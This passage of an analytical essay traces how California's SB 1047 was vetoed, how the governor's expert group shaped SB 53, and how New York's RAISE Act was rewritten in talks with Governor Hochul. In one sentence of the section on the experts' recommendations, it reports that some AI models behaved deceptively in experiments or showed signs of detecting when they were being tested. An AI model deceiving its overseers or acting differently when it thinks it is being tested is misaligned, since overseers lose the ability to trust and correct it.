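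Staying silent helped Newsom, because if he had named his terms in August and Wiener had met them, vetoing the bill in September would have been awkward. In public, Wiener did not seem to expect trouble. He told KQED in late August that Newsom gives bills "a fair shake" and that he was confident the governor would do so again.

### A month on Newsom's desk

Members of Newsom's own party in Congress objected to the bill before it reached him. Eight House Democrats wrote to him on 15 August and warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* reports. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and an ally of Newsom's, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter, according to KQED. Even London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's,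 wanted more work on it first.

Politico reported that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who wanted her seat and might have to run against her daughter for it. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Her opposition gave Newsom political cover to veto the bill, since he would be siding with senior Democrats and not only with tech companies and investors.

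Wiener had little chance to bargain with these members of Congress either. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that he first learned of her concerns when his staff received her letter, and he offered to discuss the bill at any time. She later personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway. On 6 September a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto it, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". These complaints fit the earlier text better than the version Newsom received, because three weeks before, Wiener had replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary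 test of fault in negligence cases.

Opponents of the bill included not only large companies but also Mozilla, the nonprofit-backed developer of the Firefox browser, which worried about the bill's effect on open models. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer could do all the right safety tests and still be liable after someone else changed the model. Calvin says the August text limited this risk, because the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped to cause the harm. But a developer would still have had to predict how a court would apply that test.

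The campaign to get Newsom to sign the bill had famous supporters but fewer of his close political allies. Its supporters included Elon Musk and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom not to side with "a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wanted him to sign.

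On 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, Newsom gave his clearest hints that he thought SB 1047 might do too much. Backstage, he had watched two leaders in the field argue for opposite decisions on the bill. On stage, he signed several bills against deceptive AI-generated content and said he was still undecided on SB 1047. He worried about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and that he called some of the other AI bills "more surgical".

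### The veto message

Twelve days later, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, partly because it did too little. In his veto message, he objected to using a model's cost and computing power as the trigger for regulation and suggested looking at a system's actual risks instead. Size alone did decide which developers the bill covered, and all of them had to publish a protocol, test their models and undergo audits. But the bill also took account of actual risks, because developers whose tests found dangerous capabilities had to take "reasonable steps" to mitigate them, as Wiener had explained to Lofgren. A state agency could also update the computing threshold as the technology changed.

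Wiener defended the trigger by arguing that the largest models have the greatest potential for harm and that a $100 million threshold leaves startups alone. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2024) expected the bill to affect more than the most powerful models, and mentioned open models in particular.

Newsom then argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The bill did leave those models out. But in the same message he praised more than a dozen AI bills that were also partial, each dealing with one specific risk. Wiener had already answered a similar complaint from Lofgren, writing that lawmakers in Sacramento usually consider proposals one by one and rarely expect a single bill to solve a whole problem.

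Supporters of SB 1047 did not believe that Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered too few models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the veto message line by line on his blog, thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed the explanation. Andreessen's reaction from the other side supports their suspicion. He thanked Newsom for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism", which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought Newsom wanted to regulate more models.

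Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message said the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms can both be true if a system's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a law based on size will then burden some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. But Newsom didn't propose a better measure, and he had not asked Wiener to look for one.

In the message's third argument, Newsom wrote that the bill ignored whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The first claim is accurate, because under SB 1047 the developer of a covered model had the same duties whether its customers used the model to run a power grid or to answer questions about parking.

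The second half is misleading, because the bill placed its main duties on the developer and did not regulate each function. A company that used someone else's model in a parking chatbot would not have become a developer under the bill unless it spent at least $10 million modifying the model. There was also a reason to ignore the setting, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not use a system that its operator has registered as high-risk. A rule about approved uses would therefore do little to stop them. Ng argued instead that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications and leave the technology alone. The objection is the most substantial in the message and reflects a real disagreement about how to regulate AI.

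Finally, Newsom said he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued similarly in August that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Wiener's public reply after the veto was angry, but he had given a better one in his August letter to Lofgren. In it he cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about chemical and biological weapons, and draft guidance from the federal standards agency, NIST. He also argued that a state that waits for the standards to be completely clear will never pass a law.

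The evidence at the time partly supported both of them. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, but it also described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still a research problem. It concluded that a law should be flexible, and it thought the requirement for safety protocols was flexible because companies would choose the details themselves.

Newsom rejected SB 1047 for lacking a trajectory analysis, but no bill could have met that demand in September 2024 because he was only then commissioning one. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), released on the day of the veto, said he had asked a group of experts to produce the analysis.

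### What Newsom left out and what he conceded

The veto message does not mention liability, audits, the shutdown requirement or open models, although opponents had attacked the bill on these points for months and Newsom had raised open models at Dreamforce. It also says a Board of Frontier Models would oversee the models' development, but according to Calvin, the board's job was to oversee the state agency's work under the bill.

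Newsom conceded a good deal, though. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face "severe consequences" that were clear and enforceable. Lofgren had told him and the speaker that states should defer to the federal government on this subject, but Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

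These statements did Newsom little harm at the time, but they made a second veto harder to justify. If Wiener returned with a narrower bill based on the findings of Newsom's own experts, the governor could not easily say that the risks were imaginary or that the state had no role. Newsom's spokesperson Bob Salladay also left open the possibility of a later bill when he said that protecting the public and encouraging innovation was "not a binary choice".

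### Why Wiener came back with a new bill

Wiener did not try to override the veto. He was short of votes in the Assembly and would also have needed every Democrat who had voted for the bill to defy both Newsom and Pelosi. An attempt would probably have failed and annoyed Newsom, whose signature he needed for the next bill. In his statement on the veto, he looked forward to "engaging with the Governor's AI safety working group" the following year.

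The veto gave Wiener some information about what Newsom might sign, much of it from the provisions that the veto message did not object to. These included published safety plans, as well as the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which even Lofgren supported. A bill made up mostly of these provisions was therefore a reasonable guess, and this time Wiener could wait for the experts' report before settling the details.

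SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not resolve most of the objections in his veto message. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, its disclosure rules apply to "the largest AI companies". It therefore leaves out the small, specialized models that Newsom had worried about, and it could give the public the same false sense of security. Its main duties also apply to developers regardless of how their customers use the models. The complaint about evidence was the only one that clearly no longer applied, because the experts had reported by then. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the law as building on their recommendations.

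Newsom may have changed his mind about size thresholds after reading the report. Or he may have cared less about a poorly chosen threshold once the duties it triggered were lighter, since a company that poses no danger loses little by publishing a safety plan. The second explanation is more likely, and it fits his remarks at Dreamforce. It implies that his main objection to SB 1047 was how much the bill demanded of developers, which the veto message barely discusses. If Wiener had taken the message literally, he would have spent 2025 writing a broader bill that covered small models and high-risk uses, and Newsom would probably have vetoed that one too.

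## The governor's expert group and the making of SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom named the experts who would lead the "empirical trajectory analysis" he wanted. He did so in a press release and in an emailed statement mentioned in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), not in the veto message. People often confuse these documents. Wiener later told an Assembly committee that Newsom had set up the group in his veto message, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, and KQED reported the same. Neither the message nor the press release committed Newsom to sign a bill based on the group's findings. The Office of the Governor of California said only that he would keep working with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

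### The group and its timetable

Three people led the group. Fei-Fei Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Jennifer Tour Chayes is dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, starting with a scientific analysis of what frontier models could do, how they might develop and what risks they posed.

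The leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models expected to share a draft in the first quarter of 2025, take comments, and give the governor and the legislature a final report by summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). That schedule would leave legislators a couple of months to act before their session ended in September. It also meant Wiener had to start a new bill before he knew what the experts would recommend.

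The expert group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments (Office of the Governor of California, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025). It received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and nonprofit groups. Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies that had hidden evidence of harm, because AI companies already publish a lot about safety. Others disagreed about whether computing power is a sensible trigger for regulation. The final version, dated 17 June, kept the tobacco and oil comparisons and added newer evidence of risk.

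Newsom praised the report the same day. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), he thanked the experts for an "important report" and contrasted California's approach with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in President Trump's spending bill. Wiener had not yet put the recommendations into a bill, so Newsom could praise them without taking a position on one.

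### What the experts recommended

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation. They offered lawmakers eight principles, summed up in the phrase "trust but verify", which meant relying on what developers know about their own models while making sure that outsiders could check the developers' claims.

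The experts' most useful conclusion for Wiener was that AI policy needed evidence, but that this could include simulations, safety tests and the history of other industries as well as observed harm. Newsom and Lofgren had both insisted that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence, which could have meant waiting until a model had done serious damage. The experts pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also acknowledged that specialists disagree about the gravest risks, with some expecting large-scale harm within months and others not for decades. They proposed passing laws that would help produce the missing evidence.

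They also reported that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Other models had behaved deceptively in experiments or had shown signs of detecting when they were being tested.

The experts wanted developers to tell the public more about where they get their training data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They cited a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which the average score was 31 percent for information about reducing risks and 15 percent for information about the effects of models in use. The experts expected disclosure to cost little because companies already produce much of this information for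 themselves.

The governor's expert group did not think disclosure was enough, since a developer can only disclose what it knows. The group called third-party risk assessment "essential". Its most specific proposal was a safe harbor for independent researchers, who can lose access to a model, or even be sued, if they test it in ways the company's terms of service forbid. The group also wrote favorably about third-party auditing but did not recommend that the state require regular audits.

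The experts advised considering whistleblower protections for people who report dangers as well as people who report crimes. For example, an employee might see a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy but not of any law. The experts left open whether to protect contractors too, which they thought could improve accountability but would cost developers more.

The expert group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them. It wanted the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms and expand it later, because broad criteria in other fields had sometimes produced more reports than officials could use.

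Finally, the expert group discussed which developers a law should cover. It said computing power should not be the only test, although it could serve as an easy first filter. The group was more wary of general measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. Whatever measure lawmakers chose, the group said, officials would need a way to update the threshold and, if necessary, replace the measure.

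The experts said very little about legal liability, which had been central to the fight over SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called serious discussion of liability "notably absent".

### Criticism of the group's membership

Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before Newsom chose her, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) says she also lobbied against it. The obvious objection to the group is that Newsom vetoed a bill and then asked one of its opponents how to replace it. The group's leaders also decided what to cover based on their own understanding of his request, and they thanked him and his colleagues for engaging with them on the report. This doesn't prove that Newsom steered them, but they did not work entirely independently of him.

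MultiState thought that perhaps the most surprising thing about the expert group's draft report was how closely its principles matched the final version of SB 1047. Transformer found it ironic that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed".

Both comparisons are somewhat too strong. The experts supported the parts of SB 1047 that would have let outsiders see what developers were doing, such as published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. But they did not recommend its duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement or its penalties for causing a catastrophe. Li had objected mainly to SB 1047's effect on open models, so she could support more disclosure without changing her mind about much.

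The group also included people besides its three leaders. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, reviewed the draft, and the experts took their summary of the risks largely from an international report he had led. Once the experts had reached conclusions that Wiener liked, Li's earlier opposition to SB 1047 helped Wiener, because companies could easily have dismissed the same recommendations from a panel of people who had campaigned for the bill.

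### From a narrow bill to a broader one

Wiener began 2025 cautiously, with a February version of SB 53 that focused largely on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. According to MultiState, some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. When the experts' draft came out in March, Wiener praised its "brilliant research and thoughtful recommendations" and said it built on conversations legislators had begun the year before.

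He still did not expand the bill right away. The Senate passed the narrow version 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost three weeks before the final report. That vote is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of the eventual law, and eight of them voted against the much broader text in September.

Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July to require large developers to publish their safety protocols, release a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents. He called the text a "working draft" and asked for comments. He also said on social media that it imposed "No liability".

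Wiener and the groups backing the bill presented these additions as the experts' ideas. Encode AI (2025) announced that the amendments "would codify" the expert group's recommendations. In a five-paragraph statement to the Assembly's privacy committee, he attached Newsom's name to the expert group or its report three times. These mentions were clearly meant for the governor as well as the committee.

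The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then strengthened the bill in most respects. It added annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own protocols. The committee said the audits carried out the experts' recommendations on outside assessment. They would not begin until 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. To spare startups, the committee also limited the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Wiener later said that he and the committee had agreed on the changes.

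### Two rounds of cuts

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors which bills with significant costs can proceed. In August, SB 53 was one of about 260 bills waiting there. On 11 August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote directly to Newsom, asking that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Two days before the committee's vote, Wiener said he was negotiating with tech opponents and trying to persuade Newsom to sign the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

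The committee approved an amended bill by 11 to 1 on 29 August. Transformer reports that this amendment removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. On 5 September, another rewrite made dozens of additions and deletions. When the bill returned to Bauer-Kahan's committee six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed a dozen ways in which it had become narrower since July "to address opposition concerns". Apart from the audits and the threshold, the main ones were:

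- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department would make recommendations to the legislature.
- Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, unless someone died or was injured as a result.
- Developers could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, where the July text had required them to publish their assessments.
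- The maximum fine fell by 90 percent.

A few changes made the bill stricter. The July version had defined a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, and the final one lowered that number to 50. Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot". The final bill also required developers below the new revenue threshold to publish a basic report on each frontier model.

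The participants in the rewriting are roughly known, but not which changes each one requested. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet. After Newsom signed the bill, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group was proud to have worked on it with both him and Wiener. Encode was one of the bill's three backing groups, along with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

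When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the amendments on 17 September, he said he couldn't recall many of the details. When it asked his staff who had been involved in particular edits, they replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". The outlet found nobody in the Capitol who would take credit for the edits. Wiener still needed Newsom's signature and had good reason not to embarrass anyone, but without these answers it is impossible to tell which cuts Newsom's office wanted and which it merely accepted.

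### Both sides quote the experts

Even after the cuts, the main trade groups (TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. In a joint letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that SB 53 should follow the experts' findings more closely, and they did not dispute the findings themselves.

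Their better argument was about company size. The experts had warned against thresholds based on general features of a developer, and annual revenue is one. A small company with a dangerous model would escape the bill's main duties, and Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047. But Bommasani and colleagues had written that an exemption based on revenue could make sense if lawmakers wanted to protect startups, and the committee had added the threshold for that reason. SB 53 also combined revenue with computing power, so it did not cover large companies that were only trying out AI.

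The trade groups were less convincing when they quoted the experts to oppose sending summaries of internal risks to the state. In the passage they quoted, the experts advised caution about disclosing specific vulnerabilities but said general information about risks could be public. Elsewhere, the experts wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government kept it secure. The bill made the risk summaries confidential.

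Anthropic cited the experts to argue the opposite, telling the legislature that SB 53 was "in keeping with direction from Governor Newsom" and his working group, and that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. By then the bill no longer required audits, so outsiders would have had much less opportunity to verify anything.

### Delay, or a bill that Newsom could hardly disown?

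The expert group may have served as a delay that let Newsom avoid the issue for a year and got Wiener used to asking for less. Or it may have given Wiener a set of proposals that the governor would find awkward to reject, which Wiener had lacked in 2024.

The late cuts are a rough test of whether the experts' support protected a provision. If it did, the cuts should have fallen mostly on provisions they had not recommended, instead of hitting their main recommendations just as often. The table compares their advice with the bill after the July committee amendments and the bill that Newsom signed.

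| Experts' advice | July bill | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about safety practices and testing | Required | Required, in less detail |
| Assessment by third parties | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits, but large developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators |
| Safe harbor for independent researchers | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection that goes beyond lawbreaking | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
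| Incident reports from developers and the public, with narrow criteria at first | Both, including some incidents without harm | Both, but mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |
| A way to update the law's scope | Attorney general can change it | State department advises the legislature |
| Avoid general measures of company size | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |

The loss of the audits is the strongest evidence that the experts' support offered limited protection. Outside verification was half of their motto, and the requirement would have cost developers nothing for more than four years. The San Francisco Public Press calls auditing one of their top recommendations. That slightly overstates their position, because they had praised outside assessment in general without proposing a yearly audit, and some commenters had warned them that the evaluation industry was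 immature. The audits were also a recent addition that was not in the text Wiener published on 8 July and lasted only about six weeks. He may have valued them partly as something he could concede, though there is no direct evidence of that.

The other cuts are harder to judge against the report. The experts had taken no side on contractors, so removing contractors from the bill did not contradict the report. They had advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, which gives some support to the change on stolen weights. But this was a strange place to narrow the bill, because news of a theft is not much of a warning once someone has been injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

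But the central recommendations survived. Large developers still had to publish their safety plans, report on new models and disclose serious incidents, and some of their employees could report dangers without retaliation. The trade groups thought the whistleblower section unnecessary and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, but they got neither change.

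The signed law was also much broader than Wiener's February bill. A group that existed only to wear him down would probably have left him with a narrower bill. He may have always planned to add more and kept the February bill small while he waited. Even then, the report gave him a reason to expand it that Newsom had already endorsed in public.

The group probably didn't cause Wiener's largest concession, which was to give up on liability. The February bill was mostly about whistleblowers, and it came before the experts had published even a draft. The veto is a simpler explanation. But the experts' silence on liability made it harder to bring back, because Wiener could no longer present a liability bill as the governor's own policy.

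The delay is hard to blame on the expert group alone, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and Wiener would have needed to pass a new bill in 2025 even without the group. But the group's timetable did force him to make most of his changes in the second house, with only two months left in the session, which left less time for public debate about the final text.

The evidence suggests that the group helped Wiener, mostly with getting Newsom's signature and much less with the bill's details. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, he would have had to explain publicly why he was rejecting a bill based on his own experts' work. He could have done so, perhaps by citing their warning about company size. In early September, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident the bill would become law that month. Removing the audits carried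 no comparable risk for Newsom, because it happened in private negotiations and nobody had to defend it.

The three experts endorsed the law in the press release announcing Newsom's signature, rather than objecting to the cuts, which could have made the cuts more embarrassing. They wrote cautiously that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

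## Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act and the sponsors' reply

Like Wiener in 2024, the New York sponsors bargained with companies long before they bargained with the governor. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said he sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second that December. He got marked-up copies back both times. More arrived after the sponsors published the bill in March 2025, and they amended it in May and June.

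The sponsors had given up two of their four original aims before Hochul asked for anything, which left them with less to trade when she did. When Bores introduced the bill, he released a memo listing four things that AI labs should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), earlier amendments had removed the outside audits and the whistleblower protections. Bores explained that his office thought state labor law already covered most, if not all, of the whistleblower section.

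### Six months of waiting

The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025. No published account describes a written offer from Hochul before December, and the sponsors spent the summer and autumn pressing her in public. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Gounardes and Bores replied in a joint statement that Altman was right and that New York needed the RAISE Act for exactly this reason (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*). When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, the sponsors said it was New York's turn.

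In their September statement, a press release published by the New York State Senate, the sponsors wrote that California and New York could together create a "de facto national standard" through SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December, Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, used the same phrase against them, arguing that New York should copy SB 53. Her argument was stronger, because two matching laws make a clearer standard than two different ones.

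Little is known about the private contact during these months. Bores told Tech Brew in November that he felt good about the bill, that "ongoing conversations" were taking place, and that he expected the formal amendment process to start soon. He didn't say what the governor's staff wanted. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources later described the redline as Hochul's office "doubling down", which suggests that her staff had already taken a similar position in conversation, but City & State New York describes the redline as the start of negotiations. Both accounts could be right if the earlier talks were informal and produced no text.

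Unnamed sources suggested to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that Hochul waited so long to act on the bill to extract as much as possible from both sides. That may be true, but waits this long are normal in Albany.

Whatever the reason, waiting improved Hochul's position. When the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, SB 53 was still a short bill about whistleblowers. Wiener did not add requirements for safety plans and incident reports until July. If Hochul had taken up the RAISE Act in June, she could still have asked for cuts, but with no California law to copy, she would have had to write and defend her own alternative.

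### The redline of 9 December

On 8 December, Hochul told reporters that New York was "an AI supportive state" and that she had many ideas about how to manage the technology, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). The RAISE Act formally reached her the next day, which started her ten-day period to act on it. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that she sent legislators her redline that same day, replacing the whole bill with a near-copy of SB 53. These were her first known written terms, and the sponsors had only until 20 December to change them.

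Hochul gained an advantage by replacing the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, because the sponsors then had to win back everything distinctive in their bill. If she had marked up the legislature's bill instead, she would have had to ask for each deletion, and the sponsors could have contested them one at a time. The sponsors also had to explain what was wrong with a law they had praised in September, while Hochul could answer any request by pointing to the value of matching California.

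The offer looked final. Lapowsky's sources thought that striking every word with only days to go was a bad sign for further talks, and one of them called the message an ultimatum. City & State New York later wrote that Hochul had treated the proposal as her best offer and that legislators could not accept so much weakening, which seemed to leave a stalemate. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted California's text.

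The people who called the offer final were probably not neutral, however. Lapowsky's sources spoke of the RAISE Act as the better law, and one complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook" because it dropped a provision aimed at companies such as DeepSeek that train small models on the output of large ones. If they were on the sponsors' side, telling a reporter about the redline was a way of replying to it. Publicity could embarrass Hochul while she still had time to change her mind, and an ultimatum would attract more of it than an opening bid. Bores sounded less gloomy on the record, telling WRVO a week after the redline that conversations with Hochul's office were continuing and calling SB 53 a "good first step that states should build upon".

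Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul went further than Tech:NYC wanted, which is also uncertain. The group declined to comment. Its public position was close to Hochul's. The American Prospect reported that a Tech:NYC representative had told the New York Times that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law. Samuels told WRVO that the California law was workable and that New York should copy it. Her remarks appeared after news of the redline came out, so she may have been welcoming an offer more generous than her group had requested. At most, the anonymous account shows that Tech:NYC would have kept a few provisions that Hochul cut.

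Much of this story depends on anonymous sources. Lapowsky relied on two people who had reviewed the redline, Axios on others who had reviewed it, and WRVO on three people familiar with the talks. These may have been the same few people, so the agreement among the three outlets is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hochul's spokespeople did not discuss the details.

Later evidence supports the central claim. In May 2026, Bores confirmed on the record that redlines had come from "the executive" and had weakened the bill, according to the New York Editorial Board transcript. The final law also follows SB 53 closely, as one would expect if the negotiators had started from that text. The reported veto threat, the "take it or leave it" message and the claim about Tech:NYC have no comparable support.

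### How the stalemate broke

Hochul could threaten a veto, which the legislature was very unlikely to override. But she could not enact California's text on her own. Both houses would have to pass the chapter amendment, and the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader largely decide which bills get a vote. If they and the sponsors refused her terms, she would have to either sign the bill the legislature had passed in June or veto it and leave New York without a law.

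Hochul had reasons to avoid both signing the June bill and vetoing it. She plainly disliked the bill, but the day before the redline she told reporters that it would be "devastating" if the federal government stopped governors from protecting their citizens. Three days later President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and a veto would then have looked like obedience to it. Meanwhile, dozens of parents organized by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, were pleading with her to sign the bill with minimal changes. One of them was Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam.

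The sponsors also had a lot to lose from a veto, since they had spent more than a year on the bill and Bores was running for Congress partly on his record on AI. But an ultimatum works best when the other side is clearly better off accepting it, and the sponsors would have given up little in policy terms by refusing a second copy of SB 53. They could have claimed credit for passing a law, but they could also have walked away and blamed Hochul for siding with the industry. This made their refusal believable and gave her a reason to add something.

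According to Axios, Bores said that he, Gounardes and Hochul negotiated during the week of 15 December. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed on the revised bill on Friday, 19 December. Hochul signed the original bill the same day, one day before her deadline. WRVO's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) counts 73 bills that she signed and 49 that she vetoed as the week ended.

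Accounts differ on who persuaded Hochul to change her position. City & State New York credits "legislative leaders" with strengthening her proposal, while MultiState describes a compromise between her and Bores. Neither explains what the leaders did. Hochul needed their consent because they would have to bring the amendment to a vote. They also dealt with her on many other matters and could have pressed her in ways that the two sponsors could not, but there is no public evidence that they traded anything for the RAISE Act.

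Compared with Hochul's redline, the sponsors won a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans, a dedicated state office and higher fines for repeat violations. They still lost their original bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its coverage of companies with little revenue and most of its fines.

Hochul accepted the legislature's reporting deadline but barely moved on fines. The legislature had wanted up to $30 million for a repeat violation, and Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. They settled on $3 million, about 7 percent of the way from her figure to the legislature's.

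Hochul insisted on removing the release ban. Industry lobbyists had pressed her to do so, calling the ban vague and a danger to innovation. Bores had argued that a company shouldn't release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk, and compared this to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. After signing the bill, Hochul told reporters that having some consistency with California "makes all the sense in the world". SB 53 contains no such ban, so removing it served both consistency and the industry's request, and it's unclear from her decision which mattered more to her.

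Neither SB 53 nor the bill the legislature had passed included a dedicated regulator paid for by developers, so the new office wasn't simply a midpoint between the two. Wiener had dropped a somewhat similar idea, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047 in 2024. Hochul listed the New York office among the terms of the agreement, and the sponsors listed it among their gains, so it isn't clear who proposed it. It may have appealed to the sponsors because it could ask for more information later, and to Hochul because it answered to an official in her own administration.

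The simplest explanation for the deal is that neither side wanted a veto and Hochul had left herself room to compromise. Her concessions did not change which companies the law covered or stop anyone from releasing a model. The leak and the public anger may have led her to concede more, but the record doesn't show how much more.

### Bargaining after the vote

Hochul waited until the legislature had passed the RAISE Act before bargaining over it. Newsom's office had joined the drafting of SB 53 before the final vote, the year after he vetoed SB 1047.

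Hochul's method was faster than Newsom's. Wiener needed a new bill and another year to get a signature after Newsom's veto, while Bores and Gounardes got one ten days after Hochul's redline. SB 53 still took effect first, in January 2026, a year before New York's law will.

The New York sponsors also knew much more than Wiener did about what their governor wanted. Wiener had to infer Newsom's terms from a veto message that barely discussed what was probably his main objection, whereas Bores and Gounardes had a complete text that Hochul was apparently willing to sign. They could compare it with their own bill line by line and decide what to fight for, although they had little time.

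The New York process was harder for outsiders to follow than California's. California published the last big cuts to SB 53 in amendments, and a committee listed them alongside the trade groups' remaining complaints before the final votes. New Yorkers learned of Hochul's terms from a leak and could not read the agreed wording until January, after she had signed the bill. Outside groups therefore had no official text to comment on while the negotiators could still easily change it.

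New York legislators voted on the compromise after Hochul had signed the June bill, so rejecting the compromise would have left the stronger original in force. In California, Newsom could still reject the compromise after legislators voted on it.

New York's talks were more secretive than California's, but they left better evidence about leverage. In California, nobody outside the talks can tell which changes to SB 53 Newsom demanded and which were concessions to companies or other legislators. In New York, the leak revealed what Hochul had asked for before the last round of talks. The difference between that offer and the final law is a reasonable measure of what the sponsors gained in those ten days, though Hochul may have asked for more than she expected to get.

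### From the agreement to the 2026 amendment

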